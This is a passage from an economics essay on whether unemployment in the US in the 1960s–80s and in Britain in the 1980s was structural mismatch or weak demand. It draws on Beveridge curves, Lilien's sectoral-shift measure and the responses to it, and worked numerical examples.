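If Killingsworth was right, openings for educated workers would pile up while unemployment was still well above 4 per cent, and the economy would lie outside its old Beveridge curve. The Council saw no reason to expect bottlenecks before unemployment fell to 4 per cent. On its account, vacancies would rise as unemployment fell, but only as far as they had in earlier booms.

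The example of the machinists and nurses shows why unemployment figures could not settle the debate. With one vacancy for machinists and four for nurses, 7.1 people were out of work. If a tax cut raised vacancies by half in both occupations, to 1.5 and 6, unemployment would settle at 3.9 among machinists and 1.1 among nurses. The total would be 5.0, the same as before demand moved between the occupations, but employers would have 7.5 vacancies open instead of 5. More spending can therefore reduce unemployment even where mismatch is severe, but it leaves more jobs unfilled and probably makes wages and prices grow faster.

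The rates for each group are ambiguous too. The machinists' unemployment rate falls from 11.0 to 7.8 per cent and the nurses' from 3.2 to 2.2. The machinists' drop is far larger in percentage points, as the Council predicted for the disadvantaged. But the ratio of their rate to the nurses' rises from 3.4 to about 3.6, which Killingsworth's side could present as a widening gap.

### The tax cut

The tax cut took effect in March 1964 and was worth about $14 billion a year. The early results fit Killingsworth's argument. He told congressional hearings that unemployment had fallen from 5.4 to 4.8 per cent by the first quarter of 1965, less than halfway to the Council's target. Teenage unemployment was still 14.5 per cent. The rate for Black workers had risen from 205 to 210 per cent of the white rate. Factory overtime was at its highest since the figures began in 1956, and employers in machine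 tools, chemicals and steel were complaining that they could not find skilled workers.

Neither of the last two facts is strong evidence for a twist. The ratio between two groups can widen slightly in any recovery, as the example shows. The economist Garth Mangum told the same hearings that anyone impressed by skill shortages should reread the trade journals of the 1930s, in which employers complained of them throughout the Depression.

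Unemployment then fell much faster, to 4.1 per cent at the end of 1965 and, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), to 3.8 per cent by February 1966. It had fallen past Killingsworth's limit of a little below 5 per cent less than a year after his testimony.

During 1965, unemployment fell most among the least educated workers. The rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent for workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 per cent for those with only a high school diploma, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent for college graduates. The fall was larger for the less educated groups both in percentage points and as a proportion of their initial rates.

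These figures come from the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). Congress had created the Commission in August 1964, when fear of automation was high. Only two of its fourteen members, the chairman Howard Bowen and Solow, were economists, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Solow was already involved in the dispute. The other members included union leaders, businessmen and the sociologist Daniel Bell.

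The Commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and concluded that faster technological progress had not caused the high unemployment since the Korean War. Demand had not kept up with growth in output per hour and the labour force. The Commission calculated that an extra 0.4 per cent of economic growth a year between 1953 and 1960 would have stopped unemployment from rising. Technology influenced which workers lost their jobs and where, but how many were out of work and for how long depended on demand.

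The calculation shows how much more output the country needed, but not whether employers could have found the workers to produce it. The Commission addressed that question using the experience of 1965 and a picture of the labour market as a queue, in which employers rank applicants by schooling, experience and sometimes prejudice. They hire from the front and reach the back only when demand is strong. A diploma can move someone forward even if the job does not require it.

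The queue gives another explanation for the divergence that Killingsworth found. Between 1952 and 1965 the share of the labour force with at least four years of high school rose from 43.3 to 57.5 per cent, and the share with eight years of schooling or less fell from 37.9 to 23.4. Each new graduate joined the queue ahead of less-schooled workers, whose unemployment could therefore rise relative to everyone else's even if no job had become more demanding.

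Killingsworth's research on Black unemployment fits the queue rather well. The unemployment gap between Black and white workers was widest at the middle levels of education, and Nat Weinberg of the car workers' union told the hearings that Black high-school graduates had higher unemployment than white dropouts. A simple shortage of schooling would not produce this pattern. In *Negro Unemployment*, Killingsworth (1966) doubted that discrimination was the main reason for the gap, and at the hearings he blamed the poor quality of schools for Black children. Weinberg thought employers could follow their prejudices when ten people applied for one job, but not when jobs outnumbered applicants.

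Despite their quarrel, the two sides largely agreed on policy. The Commission recommended that the government expand training, employ people whom employers would not hire, and use computers to match workers with jobs nationwide. Killingsworth wanted much the same measures but thought them urgent at any level of demand.

### War, the draft and schooling

Killingsworth still denied in 1979 that the tax cut had refuted him. Unemployment reached its low of 3.3 per cent early in 1969, 2.1 points below its level in early 1964. He attributed 1.6 of those points to other things:

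- 0.9 to the Vietnam War, which took young men out of the civilian labour force and led others to enrol in college;
- 0.5 to the growth of government work programmes and a decision in 1965 to count the people in them as employed;
- 0.2 to a new definition of unemployment in 1967.

Without these, he reckoned, the rate would not have fallen below about 4.9 per cent, close to his forecast of 1963.

These estimates are for 1969, however, and the forecast had already failed by the winter of 1965–66. The new definition of 1967 came too late to explain that failure, and the draft and the work programmes had had much less time to grow. Killingsworth's forecast for February 1966 would hold only if such effects had already lowered the unemployment rate by about a full percentage point.

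War spending also raises total demand, and if it put less-schooled people to work, they were able to do the jobs. But it did not create the same jobs as a tax cut. Killingsworth reports that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries. Government purchases of aircraft and ammunition raise demand for factory workers in particular, which partly reverses a twist in demand toward the educated. The years after 1965 are therefore a poor test of what general spending could do.

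He also found that fewer men with little schooling had jobs in 1969 than in 1965, despite the boom. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group was shrinking as older workers retired and better-educated ones replaced them. Rising schooling also complicates the Council's case, because it may have supplied the skilled workers Killingsworth had feared would be lacking. If so, mismatch was easing while demand rose.

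In February 1966 the Commission itself warned that the economy was nearing the point where inflation became a danger. Unemployment below 4 per cent had disproved the idea that it could not fall below about 5, but whether it could stay that low with stable prices depended on how many jobs were going unfilled.

### The missing vacancies

Neither side in the automation debate had much data on unfilled jobs beyond the help-wanted index, although the United States had unemployment figures by age, race, schooling and occupation. Killingsworth told Congress in 1965 that the country lacked adequate information on the number and kinds of unfilled jobs. He relied on overtime and employers' complaints as evidence, while Solow had to use vacancy figures from Australia.

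The National Bureau of Economic Research held a conference on the problem with money from the Department of Labor and published the papers in 1966 as *The Measurement and Interpretation of Job Vacancies*. In the *Introduction and Summary*, Ferber (1966) called the existing studies of structural unemployment circumstantial because they had no vacancy data. He proposed an index of imbalance, calculated from the numbers of unemployed people and vacancies in each occupation and area. The index would be zero if they matched perfectly and one if no unemployed person was in the same occupation and area as any vacancy.

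The data for the index were hard to collect. In a trial in Illinois, only a quarter of 62 employers kept formal records of vacancies. Researchers in Rochester, New York, checked their classifications with employers and found that they had assigned about 25 per cent of vacancies below the professional and managerial level to the wrong occupation. The Harvard economist John Dunlop, supported by Killingsworth, made the more basic objection that many large firms hired from outside only for a few junior posts and filled the rest by promotion. A firm short of experienced machinists might therefore advertise for a trainee, and a survey would record demand for the wrong skill.

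The Department of Labor was meanwhile running its own experiment in 16 metropolitan areas, and in some of them at least 90 per cent of employers replied. The early results included skilled welders in October 1964:

| Area | Vacancies | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 187 | 112 |
| Birmingham | 89 | 53 |
| Portland | 12 | 100 |
| Total | 288 | 265 |

Across the three cities, the total numbers of welders and vacancies are nearly equal. The movers index is 0.34, so about 89 of the 265 applicants would have had to leave Portland to equalise tightness. The hires-lost index is 0.10. The obstacle was distance, since a welder in Portland had the skill that employers in Milwaukee wanted. A training programme would not have helped him, and extra spending would have done so only if it reached Portland or if he could afford to move.

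Figures like these for every large occupation, before and after the tax cut, would have gone a long way to settling the argument.

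## Sectoral shifts or recessions: the United States, 1970–1990

The United States still had no national count of vacancies when its Beveridge curve began to shift. In the 1970s job adverts increased without the usual fall in unemployment, and the curve shifted outward over several years. It shifted back inward in the second half of the 1980s. Blanchard and Diamond, who rescaled the help-wanted index into a vacancy rate, found that unemployment fell by two percentage points between the end of 1984 and 1988 while the vacancy rate stayed roughly the same.

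According to Ghayad and Dickens in *What Can We Learn by Disaggregating the Unemployment-Vacancy Relationship?*, the outward shift of the Beveridge curve occurred mostly among blue-collar workers. It affected both the short-term and the long-term unemployed, whereas the shift after 2009 affected only the long-term unemployed. Mismatch would produce a blue-collar shift if demand was moving from factories to offices and hospitals, but so would a rise in factory layoffs for any other reason. Elsby and colleagues found that the shift disappeared when they held the flow into unemployment constant. This does not rule out mismatch, because a shift in demand can itself cause layoffs. The dispute of the 1980s was over whether so many people were losing their jobs because the whole economy was in recession or because demand was moving from some industries to others.

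The distance between unemployed workers and vacant jobs may also have played a part. In the discussion of Blanchard and Diamond's paper, Katharine Abraham remarked that the curves of individual states did not seem to have shifted as much as the national one. As with the machinists and nurses, if some states boom while others slump, each can stay on its own curve while the national average moves outward.

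### Lilien's spread

In 1982 the economist David Lilien proposed a way to measure shifts in demand without any vacancy figures. His idea was that if demand is moving between industries, some will be growing much faster than others. He therefore calculated, for each year,

spread = √(sum over industries of s × (g − G)²)

where s is an industry's share of total employment, g is the growth of its employment over the year and G is the growth of total employment. If every industry grows by 2 per cent, the spread is zero. If half the workforce is in industries growing by 5 per cent and the other half in industries shrinking by 1 per cent, total employment still grows by 2 per cent but the spread is 3 percentage points.

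Rissman's *Measuring labor market turbulence* describes how Lilien used annual figures for 11 industries from 1948 to 1980 to measure the spread of employment growth rates across industries. The spread peaked in recessions, when unemployment was also rising. Lilien then regressed the unemployment rate on the spread in the current and previous year, the previous year's unemployment rate, a time trend, and unexpected growth in the money supply, a proxy for changes in total demand.

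Abraham and Katz (1986), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, fitted the same equation to almost the same years and got estimates very close to Lilien's. The spread averaged 2.5 points. When it was one standard deviation (1.3 points) higher, unemployment was about 0.7 points higher that year and, if the spread then returned to normal, still about 0.5 points higher the next. Lilien concluded that shifts of demand between industries caused half or more of the cyclical variation in post-war unemployment.

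If Lilien was right, much of what economists called recessions was the disruption of moving workers from one industry to another, and higher spending or lower interest rates could do little about it. Killingsworth had made a similar argument about levels of schooling rather than industries. Janet Yellen, commenting on Blanchard and Diamond's paper in 1989, called the structural view "a hardy perennial" that appears whenever unemployment stays high, and noted that many American economists had held it in 1939. Lilien's version was widely accepted for a few years.

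### What a plain recession does to the spread

Abraham and Katz showed that the spread of employment growth rates across industries can rise in a recession even if no demand has moved between industries. This happens because industries with slower long-run growth also contract more in recessions.

Suppose that services and manufacturing employ equal numbers of people. In a normal year, employment grows by 3 per cent in services and 1 per cent in manufacturing. For each percentage point that national output growth falls below its trend, job growth falls by 0.2 points in services and 1 point in manufacturing. Output growth above trend has the opposite effect.

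| Output growth compared with trend | Services jobs | Manufacturing jobs | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points above | +3.4% | +3.0% | 0.2 |
| At trend | +3.0% | +1.0% | 1.0 |
| 4 points below | +2.2% | −3.0% | 2.6 |

Only total demand changes in this economy, yet the spread is 13 times as large in the recession as in the recovery. Someone who used the spread to measure sectoral shifts would wrongly conclude that a burst of reallocation had caused the recession.

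American industries did behave this way. Across the 11 industries between 1949 and 1980, the correlation between trend growth and sensitivity to the business cycle was −0.52. The economist Laurence Weiss had worked out a second mechanism, which does not require industries to have different trends. If firms can shed workers more cheaply than they can hire them, the industries most exposed to the cycle shrink abruptly in a downturn and grow back gradually, so the spread is again wider in the downturn.

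In the example, the spread is wide when unemployment is rising, but Lilien linked a wide spread to high unemployment. Abraham and Katz connected the two by pointing out that unemployment tends to be high when it is rising. With the long-run trend removed, the correlation between the unemployment rate and its change over the year was 0.51.

Unemployment and the spread of employment growth across industries would rise together in either a sectoral shift or a recession, so their correlation could not show which was the cause. Vacancy data could. In a pure shift of demand, one industry loses jobs while another opens them, so a wide spread should go with more vacancies, whereas in a recession it should go with fewer because vacancies fall nearly everywhere.

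To measure vacancies, Abraham and Katz divided the help-wanted index by the number of people on non-farm payrolls. They then reran Lilien's equation with this ratio in place of unemployment. The spread had a negative effect, more than four times its standard error. When it was one standard deviation above normal, there were about 9 per cent fewer adverts per job in the same year, as expected in a recession.

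Newspaper adverts are a rough guide to vacancies, and they seem to have under-represented manufacturing. In 12 cities in 1975, manufacturing placed 14 per cent of the adverts whose industry researchers could identify, though it had 24 per cent of national employment. A shift of demand from factories to services should therefore have shown up all the more clearly as extra adverts. In Minneapolis and St Paul, which had actual vacancy figures for 1972 to 1981, a 1 per cent rise in vacancies went with a rise of about 0.9 per cent in adverts. The test gave the same answer in Britain, where a wide spread between 1961 and 1981 went with higher unemployment and fewer registered vacancies.

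In an earlier version, Abraham and Katz (1984) also tried to remove the effects of total demand from the spread and see whether what was left could explain unemployment. They concluded that pure sectoral shifts had not been an important source of fluctuations in unemployment.

Abraham and Katz convincingly answered Lilien's claim about recessions, but they tested for a shift that leaves total demand unchanged. A shift that discouraged firms from hiring, as in Restrepo's model, would have looked like a recession in their equations. Because they wanted to explain short-term fluctuations, they also included a time trend, which absorbs any slow rise in vacancies and unemployment, so they could not tell why the curve had drifted outward over a decade.

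### Three kinds of shock

Blanchard and Diamond took on both the fluctuations and the drift, with monthly figures for the labour force, unemployment and vacancies from 1952 to 1988. First they predicted each month's figures from those of earlier months. Whatever the prediction missed was news, and they attributed the news to shocks of three kinds, which they told apart by their effects:

- an aggregate shock moves unemployment and vacancies in opposite directions for at least nine months;
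- a reallocation shock moves them in the same direction for at least nine months;
- a labour-force shock is a change in the number of people in the labour force that does not come from a change in employment.

They also assumed that the three kinds of shock are unrelated to one another. With these assumptions they could estimate how unemployment responds to each kind of shock over time, and so how much of its unpredicted movement each kind explains.

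| Time ahead | Aggregate | Reallocation | Labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| 3 years | 86% | 9% | 4% |
| About 8 years | 61% | 26% | 11% |
| About 17 years | 49% | 36% | 14% |

Aggregate shocks explain nearly everything over the few years in which recessions and recoveries happen. The finding is stronger because Blanchard and Diamond chose the assumptions most favourable to reallocation that the data allowed. They agreed with Abraham and Katz that changes in the pace of reallocation had not driven the business cycle.

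Reallocation shocks matter more over longer periods, because their effect on unemployment lasts longer than that of aggregate shocks, which almost disappears within about three years. When Blanchard and Diamond simulated the period with one kind of shock at a time, reallocation shocks alone raised unemployment by 2 percentage points between the late 1960s and 1984, then lowered it by about 1. Aggregate and labour-force shocks contributed nothing to the drift of the curve. The rest of the drift was a smooth trend that none of the shocks explained. It raised unemployment by 3 points between the early 1950s and 1975 and later lowered it by 1, with little change in vacancies.

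To help explain this trend, Blanchard and Diamond estimated a matching function for 1968 to 1981. They found that monthly hires at given levels of unemployment and vacancies fell by roughly 25 per cent over those years. The cause might have been mismatch, with workers and jobs growing farther apart in skill or location, or the unemployed might have searched less. They did not investigate which.

Commentators on the paper gave several reasons not to read the 2 points as the amount of mismatch unemployment that changes in industry created. "Reallocation" here means anything that raises unemployment and vacancies together. Christopher Sims observed that a fall in how hard people search would do that, and Abraham added that a change in the age and sex of job seekers would too. Yellen was troubled by the size of the vacancy response. In Blanchard and Diamond's theory, a reallocation shock raises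 vacancies as much as unemployment, but in their estimates it at first raised unemployment and left vacancies almost unchanged. Their explanation, that old jobs disappear before new ones open, was plausible, and their estimates did show vacancies peaking about a year later. Yellen still suspected that one of the other assumptions was wrong.

Robert Hall objected that the matching function, a formula for total hires, mainly describes how teenagers find jobs in shops and services. About half of all workers had been in their jobs for three years or more and hardly ever changed them, while teenagers and others with short spells of work did most of the moving. The function therefore gives very little weight to a steelworker who loses his job after twenty years, although he is the kind of worker mismatch is supposed to harm.

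The estimated fall in hiring also depends on how adverts relate to vacancies. Blanchard and Diamond had to extrapolate the trend in that relation, and Hall pointed out how little anyone knew about it. If adverts rose faster than true vacancies, matching would appear to worsen when it had not. Elsby and colleagues, and Ahn and Crane, later traced the movements of the 1970s more to separations than to matching, which gives some reason to suspect that this happened.

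### Slow shifts and lasting ones

Lilien's critics had shown that his spread mixed temporary changes with permanent ones. A car plant that lays off a shift in a recession and recalls it a year later widens the spread without moving any demand to another industry. Neumann and Topel (1991), in *Employment Risk, Diversification, and Unemployment*, kept the idea of sectoral shifts but looked only at lasting changes in the industry mix. Using figures for the American states since 1950, they found that these changes raised unemployment, but only for a time. Unemployment was also lower in states where demand for labour was divided among more varied industries, which makes sense if laid-off workers can find another industry hiring nearby.

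This restored support for a more limited version of Lilien's claim, which fits the recessions less well than the drift that Blanchard and Diamond found. Rissman, who had used a similar method, reports that this one supports the view that structural change and a generally tight labour market together caused the high unemployment and inflation of the 1970s. She objects that nobody can tell whether a shift is permanent until years later, so the method cannot help a central bank decide what to do now. That delay does not matter for studying the 1970s. A more serious problem is that recessions can make changes permanent. If a declining steel mill closes in a recession and never reopens, the method counts the closure as a sectoral shift, even though stronger demand might have kept the mill open for years while its workforce shrank through retirement.

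Share prices offered a way around the problem of hindsight, because investors immediately mark down the shares of industries they expect to shrink. In *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, Brainard and Cutler measured reallocation by how far share returns diverged across industries, and used vacancies to check that this measure was not simply picking up recessions. They attributed about 40 per cent of average unemployment to reallocation, but found that cyclical shocks explained much more of the variation in unemployment over time.

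The two results are compatible. When industries rise and fall, some people are always between jobs. This can account for a good part of unemployment in an average year without explaining why the rate was 8 per cent in one year and 5 per cent in another. Estimates of the lasting effect of reallocation on unemployment still differ. In *The aggregate effects of long run sectoral reallocation*, Reicher found that from 1960 to 2011 reallocation had little effect on the natural rate of unemployment, the rate when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump.

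### The curve comes back

If industrial change explains the outward shift, it should also explain why the shift reversed. But manufacturing's share of employment did not recover. In Rissman's estimates for 1954 to 1996, employment in both branches of manufacturing grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than total employment, and employment in services grew about 2 points faster. These are averages over four decades, so the pace may have varied, but the direction was the same while the curve was moving out and while it was moving in.

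Bleakley and Fuhrer, in *Shifts in the Beveridge Curve, Job Matching, and Labor Market Dynamics*, found that three changes together account for the inward shift after 1987. Matching became considerably more efficient, the labour force grew more slowly, and there was less churning (movement of workers in and out of jobs).

A single wave of newcomers raises unemployment only temporarily, but steady growth of the labour force keeps it higher. In the economy of 100 workers, five were unemployed when there were five vacancies and the labour force was constant. If the labour force instead grows by 0.2 per cent a month, with all newcomers starting out looking for work and employers keeping five vacancies per 100 workers, unemployment settles at about 5.9 per cent. If growth slows to 0.1 per cent a month, unemployment falls to about 5.5 per cent.

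Demography can help explain both the curve's outward shift and its later return. The large generation born after the Second World War reached working age in the 1960s and 1970s, and economists including Abraham and Shimer have linked this to the curve's movements. Yellen suggested that the growing share of women and teenagers in the labour force had also raised the quit rate. As the large generation aged and smaller ones followed, the labour force grew more slowly, and older workers change jobs less often. These changes may partly explain the slower labour-force growth and reduced churning that Bleakley and Fuhrer describe, though the rise in matching efficiency needs some further explanation.

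Inflation data gave a less clear picture of the recovery. Robert Gordon reported in 1989 that his estimate of the lowest unemployment rate compatible with stable inflation had risen by 2 percentage points when the curve shifted outward, but had not fallen when it shifted back. By the usual definition, this would mean that structural unemployment had not fallen either. Abraham, however, interpreted the inward shift as a sign that low unemployment was less likely to push up wages than a few years earlier.

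Computers spread through American workplaces in both decades. Firms had mainframes and computer-controlled machine tools in the 1970s, when the curve moved outward, and bought personal computers by the million in the 1980s, when it moved inward. If computers had been pushing the curve outward by leaving workers with the wrong skills, the push should have become stronger in the 1980s. Other forces could have hidden it. But Bleakley and Fuhrer found that matching efficiency rose, whereas a growing skill mismatch would have lowered it, so any harm from computers was smaller than whatever was improving matching.

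Computers may still have changed the demand for skills. The pay of college graduates rose sharply relative to that of other workers during the 1980s, which suggests that employers wanted more graduates than were available. If reallocation raises unemployment only in recessions, as Chodorow-Reich and Wieland found, the change may have affected less-educated workers in the 1980s mostly through lower wages, with little of it visible on a plot of unemployment against vacancies. The expansion that began at the end of 1982 lasted until 1990, long enough for wages to adjust.

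## Britain in the 1980s: more unemployment at the same vacancies

Britain's Beveridge curve moved much farther than the American one, which moved out and came back within two decades. The number of unemployed people in Britain rose from about half a million in the late 1960s to nearly 3.25 million in June 1986 (Dicks and Hatch, 1989, *The relationship between employment and unemployment*, Bank of England discussion paper). Most of the increase came in 1975–76 and 1980–83. The unemployment rate averaged 2.6 per cent in 1960–64, 4.8 per cent in 1973–79 and 10.5 per cent in 1980–87 (Nickell, Nunziata and colleagues, 2002, *The Beveridge Curve, Unemployment and Wages in the OECD*).

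Jackman, Layard and Pissarides (1989) point out in *On Vacancies* that the vacancy rate was the same in the slump of 1963, the boom of 1979 and the recovery of 1987, although unemployment more than quadrupled over the period. Weak demand alone would have lowered vacancies and kept them low. A loop cannot explain so large a rise in unemployment either. In the economy of 100 workers, a recovery that cuts unemployment by 0.2 points a month leaves 8 people unemployed at a vacancy level that would otherwise go with 6.7, only a fifth more.

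British vacancy figures came from Job Centres, the government's employment offices. Employers reported a growing share of their vacancies there in the 1970s and early 1980s, which would make the curve appear to move outward. Jackman and colleagues worked out a correction from the share of all hires that went through Job Centres. Wall and Zoega (2001) applied a version of it to data for 1986 to 1996 in *The British Beveridge Curve*, and the shifts they found hardly changed.

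Wall and Zoega also estimated the curve's position in most years from 1971 to 1995 by comparing Britain's ten regions:

| Year | Unemployment at the same vacancy rate (1971 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 1.2 |
| 1978 | 1.9 |
| 1981 | 2.9 |
| 1985 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 1.8 |
| 1993 | 2.7 |

These figures probably exaggerate the shifts in the curve during recessions. Wall and Zoega estimate that 10 per cent more vacancies go with about 3 per cent less unemployment, while earlier British research found 10 per cent less. On the earlier estimate, more of the rise in unemployment in the early 1980s would count as a move along the curve. Comparing years with equal vacancy rates avoids this problem and also gives a fourfold rise in unemployment.

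Wall and Zoega report that studies of these years usually found a stable flow into unemployment and a falling rate of exit from it. *Unemployment Dynamics, Duration and Equilibrium* disputes the belief that the inflow hardly mattered. But if the usual finding is right, faster job loss cannot explain the British shift as it seems to explain much of the American one in the 1970s, and matching would have had to worsen. With the square-root formula and a constant separation rate, unemployment rises from 2.6 to 10.5 per cent at unchanged vacancies only if matching efficiency falls by 54 per cent. For mismatch alone to cause this fall, the hires-lost index would have to rise from zero to 0.54, compared with 0.18 in the example where employers wanted one machinist and four nurses.

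### Factory jobs and part-time jobs

Mismatch was nonetheless a plausible explanation. Manufacturing employment fell from 9.6 million in 1975 to 5.6 million in 1995, while services employment grew from 12.5 million to over 15 million. *Skill shortages and structural unemployment in Britain* (Bean and Pissarides, 1991) describes an argument common in the press that British workers had little vocational training compared with foreign competitors and robots were replacing manual workers, so much of the unemployment of the 1980s was among the unskilled.

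Dicks and Hatch provide some of the best evidence that the kind of job mattered for unemployment. Employment rose from 23.5 million at the start of 1983 to 25.4 million in mid-1988, yet unemployment did not begin to fall until mid-1986. Using data for 1964 to 1987, they estimated that 100 extra jobs in manufacturing or the armed forces reduced unemployment by about 90, while 100 extra jobs elsewhere reduced it by only 37. By this estimate, moving 100 jobs from factories to shops and offices would raise unemployment by about 53 without changing total employment. This first equation was crude and failed several statistical tests, but later versions that separated full-time from part-time work and men from women also led them to stress the changing mix of jobs.

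Many of the new jobs were part-time, and most of those went to women. The share of working-age women in the labour force rose from 63.5 per cent in 1983 to 69.4 per cent in 1988, while the share for men fell by about 4 points during the 1980s, partly through early retirement. A part-time shop job was a poor match for a laid-off steelworker, but the obstacle was probably pay and hours more often than skill, and a training course would not have removed it.

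### Mismatch by industry, region and skill

Jackman and Roper tested the mismatch explanation with official figures on unemployment and vacancies. They found that mismatch between industries had risen in Britain but mismatch between regions had not. Evidence from other countries also made them doubt that mismatch was a major cause of the growth in unemployment.

The rise in industrial mismatch is hard to interpret. A typist or lorry driver who loses a job at a car plant counts as an unemployed car worker, even though insurance offices employ typists and supermarkets employ drivers. Mismatch between industries can therefore rise quickly even when few of the unemployed lack the skills for the vacant jobs.

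Jackman, Layard and Savouri (1990), in *Mismatch: A Framework for Thought*, left out vacancies and compared each group's unemployment rate with the national average. They reasoned that mismatch raises total unemployment when the gaps between these relative rates widen. The gaps were large enough to explain a good part of European unemployment, but they had not widened between skill groups or regions, so they could not explain the rise in unemployment.

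This test depends on using ratios, which can give a different result from gaps in percentage points, as they did in the American dispute of the 1960s. Ratios avoid counting every general slump as mismatch, but they can also hide a real change, as Burriel-Llombart and Thomas (2001) found in *Skill imbalances in the UK labour market*. Whether measured in ratios or in points, the spread of British unemployment rates between educational groups mostly followed the business cycle, but the two measures moved in opposite directions.

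Burriel-Llombart and Thomas preferred an index that compares growth in educated workers' share of the national wage bill with growth in their share of the labour force. If their wage share grows faster, demand for them is growing faster than supply. Earlier studies using this index had found imbalance growing by about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent a year from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s, and Burriel-Llombart and Thomas's estimates to 1999 also showed a steady rise, especially for graduates. Over the same two decades, manufacturers' reports of skilled shortages fell relative to reports of other shortages in the Confederation of British Industry's survey, which left out the service sector and did not define "skilled". The evidence for a growing imbalance by education is fairly good, but the index does not measure how many people the imbalance kept out of work.

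In *How Much Unemployment Is Structural?* (1988), Adrian Wood argued that Jackman and Roper's calculations might seriously understate structural unemployment, for reasons ranging from the data to the behaviour of the whole economy. Jackman and Kan (1988) replied in the same issue. Two weaknesses in the calculations seem likely to matter. Broad occupational groups hide mismatch within them, as a group combining machinists and nurses would. And if skill shortages discourage firms from advertising jobs, as in Restrepo's model, the missing vacancies do not show up in any index.

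The conclusion about regions is firmer. Wall and Zoega separated shifts in each region's Beveridge curve from changes in the differences between regions. In 1991 unemployment at a given level of vacancies rose by 39 per cent, and it would have risen by 54 per cent if regional mismatch had not narrowed. The recession that year hit the south harder than the north, which had been the weaker part of the country. Their analysis starts in 1986, after the large outward shift, but Jackman and Roper's result covers earlier years and agrees with theirs.

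### Long spells out of work

Richard Layard, Stephen Nickell and Richard Jackman gave the main rival explanation in their book *Unemployment* (1991), attributing the outward shift to a fall in the search effectiveness of the unemployed. Mitchell's critical essay *Labour market deregulation will not reduce unemployment* (2012) quotes the two possibilities they considered. Workers might have become choosier about jobs, or firms choosier about workers, for example because firms discriminated against the long-term unemployed or because the law made dismissal harder. Layard, Nickell and Jackman thought workers' choosiness was more important.

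In this account, a recession first moves the economy along its curve. As people stay out of work longer, they lose skills, confidence and contacts, and employers become wary of them. When vacancies recover, fewer of the unemployed can fill them, so the curve has shifted. Economists call this lasting effect hysteresis. The timing fits, since Dicks and Hatch report that the share of the unemployed who had been out of work for more than six months rose from about 25 per cent at the beginning of 1980 to 55 per cent at the end of 1983. Bean (1989), in *Ten Years of Mrs T*, blamed the initial rise in unemployment on tight economic policy and the government's measures against union power, and its persistence on what long unemployment did to people's search for work.

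If, in the economy of 100 workers with five vacancies, 55 per cent of the unemployed search half as effectively as the rest, unemployment settles at 6.7 instead of 5. If that 55 per cent do not search at all, or employers ignore all their applications, it settles at about 10. Even this extreme case only doubles unemployment, whereas Britain's had quadrupled.

It is also uncertain whether long unemployment itself reduced people's chances of finding work. Suppose that half of a group of newly unemployed people have a 40 per cent chance of finding work each month and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average is 25 per cent at first. After six months it is 12 per cent, because most of the first half have found work, although nobody's own chance has changed. Budd, Levine and Smith (1988), in *Unemployment, Vacancies and the Long-term Unemployed*, showed that a lower chance for the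 long-term unemployed is consistent with the observed pattern of unemployment. But such sorting also lowers the average chance, so their result does not show that long spells made people less employable. Jackman and Layard (1991) examined this question in *Does long-term unemployment reduce a person's chance of a job?*

Wall and Zoega doubted hysteresis for another reason. They found that the British curve moved out when industrial production fell and back in when it rose. Unemployment at a given level of vacancies fell by more than half between 1986 and 1990, then rose by about 55 per cent by 1993. Skills lost over years should not return that fast, and a mismatch between steelworkers and office jobs should not disappear that fast either. Long-term unemployment had a statistically significant but small effect on the curve's position between 1986 and 1995.

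However, this result comes partly from their method. The curve's position measures unemployment at given vacancies, but to allow for the business cycle, they included the unemployment rate itself among the variables explaining that position. The rate was bound to explain most of the movement and leave little for anything else. Their steep curve also makes part of every recession look like a shift. The case against hysteresis as a full explanation is good, but they have not shown that its effect was negligible.

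Changes in benefit administration may have speeded up the recovery. Dicks and Hatch found that the fall in unemployment after 1986 was partly due to the government's Restart programme, which called the long-term unemployed in for interviews, and to stricter tests of whether claimants were available for work. This supports the idea that job search mattered, although such tests can also remove people from the count without getting them a job. The official count only loosely measured job search. In 1988 about 800,000 claimants either had work or were outside the labour force, while about 750,000 people were looking for work without claiming.

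### Benefits and the curves of other countries

Benefits that last for years can let people search more slowly, so changes in benefits might explain the shift without any change in skills. Nickell and colleagues looked at this across 20 rich countries from the 1960s to the 1990s. Vacancy data existed for 18 of them. Between the 1960s and the mid-1980s the curve shifted outward in every one except Norway and Sweden, and after that the countries divided:

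| After the mid-1980s | Countries |
|---|---|
| Still moving outward | Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Moving back inward | Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Unclear, probably some return | Australia, Austria, New Zealand, Portugal |

They sorted the countries by looking at the plots, which not everyone read the same way. They quote Robert Solow, who found "no sign of a major unfavourable shift" in France or Germany while unemployment was rising there. If the grouping is roughly right, it counts against new technology as a sufficient explanation. Firms in all these countries were buying computers, so computers could have sent the curves in opposite directions only if some countries were much better than others at moving people between jobs.

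Nickell and colleagues then estimated what had moved the curves, using yearly data for 15 countries. Longer-lasting benefits shifted the curve outward, but more generous benefits did not. These estimates give little support to benefits as an explanation for Britain's shift. Their index of duration compares the benefit paid in later years of unemployment with the benefit in the first year. In Britain it was 0.87 in 1960–64, 0.54 in 1973–79 and 0.71 in 1980–87. By their estimate, the rise after the 1970s would add about 10 per cent to unemployment at given vacancies in the long run, but the net change since the early 1960s would reduce it by about 9 per cent. First-year benefits fell from 34 per cent of previous earnings in 1973–79 to 26 per cent in 1980–87. *Did the Thatcher Reforms Change British Labour Market Performance?* reports that men moved into work more slowly after the reforms of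 the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with explanations based on generous benefits and strong unions.

Home ownership had a larger estimated effect. The share of British homes owned by their occupiers rose from 43 per cent in the early 1960s to 60 per cent in 1980–87, which by the same estimate would raise unemployment at given vacancies by more than half. The proposed reason is that owners find it harder to move to where the jobs are, which would be a form of regional mismatch. But Jackman and Roper had found no rise in regional mismatch. The ownership figures are also mostly interpolated between censuses, and almost anything that grew steadily over the period could produce the same correlation.

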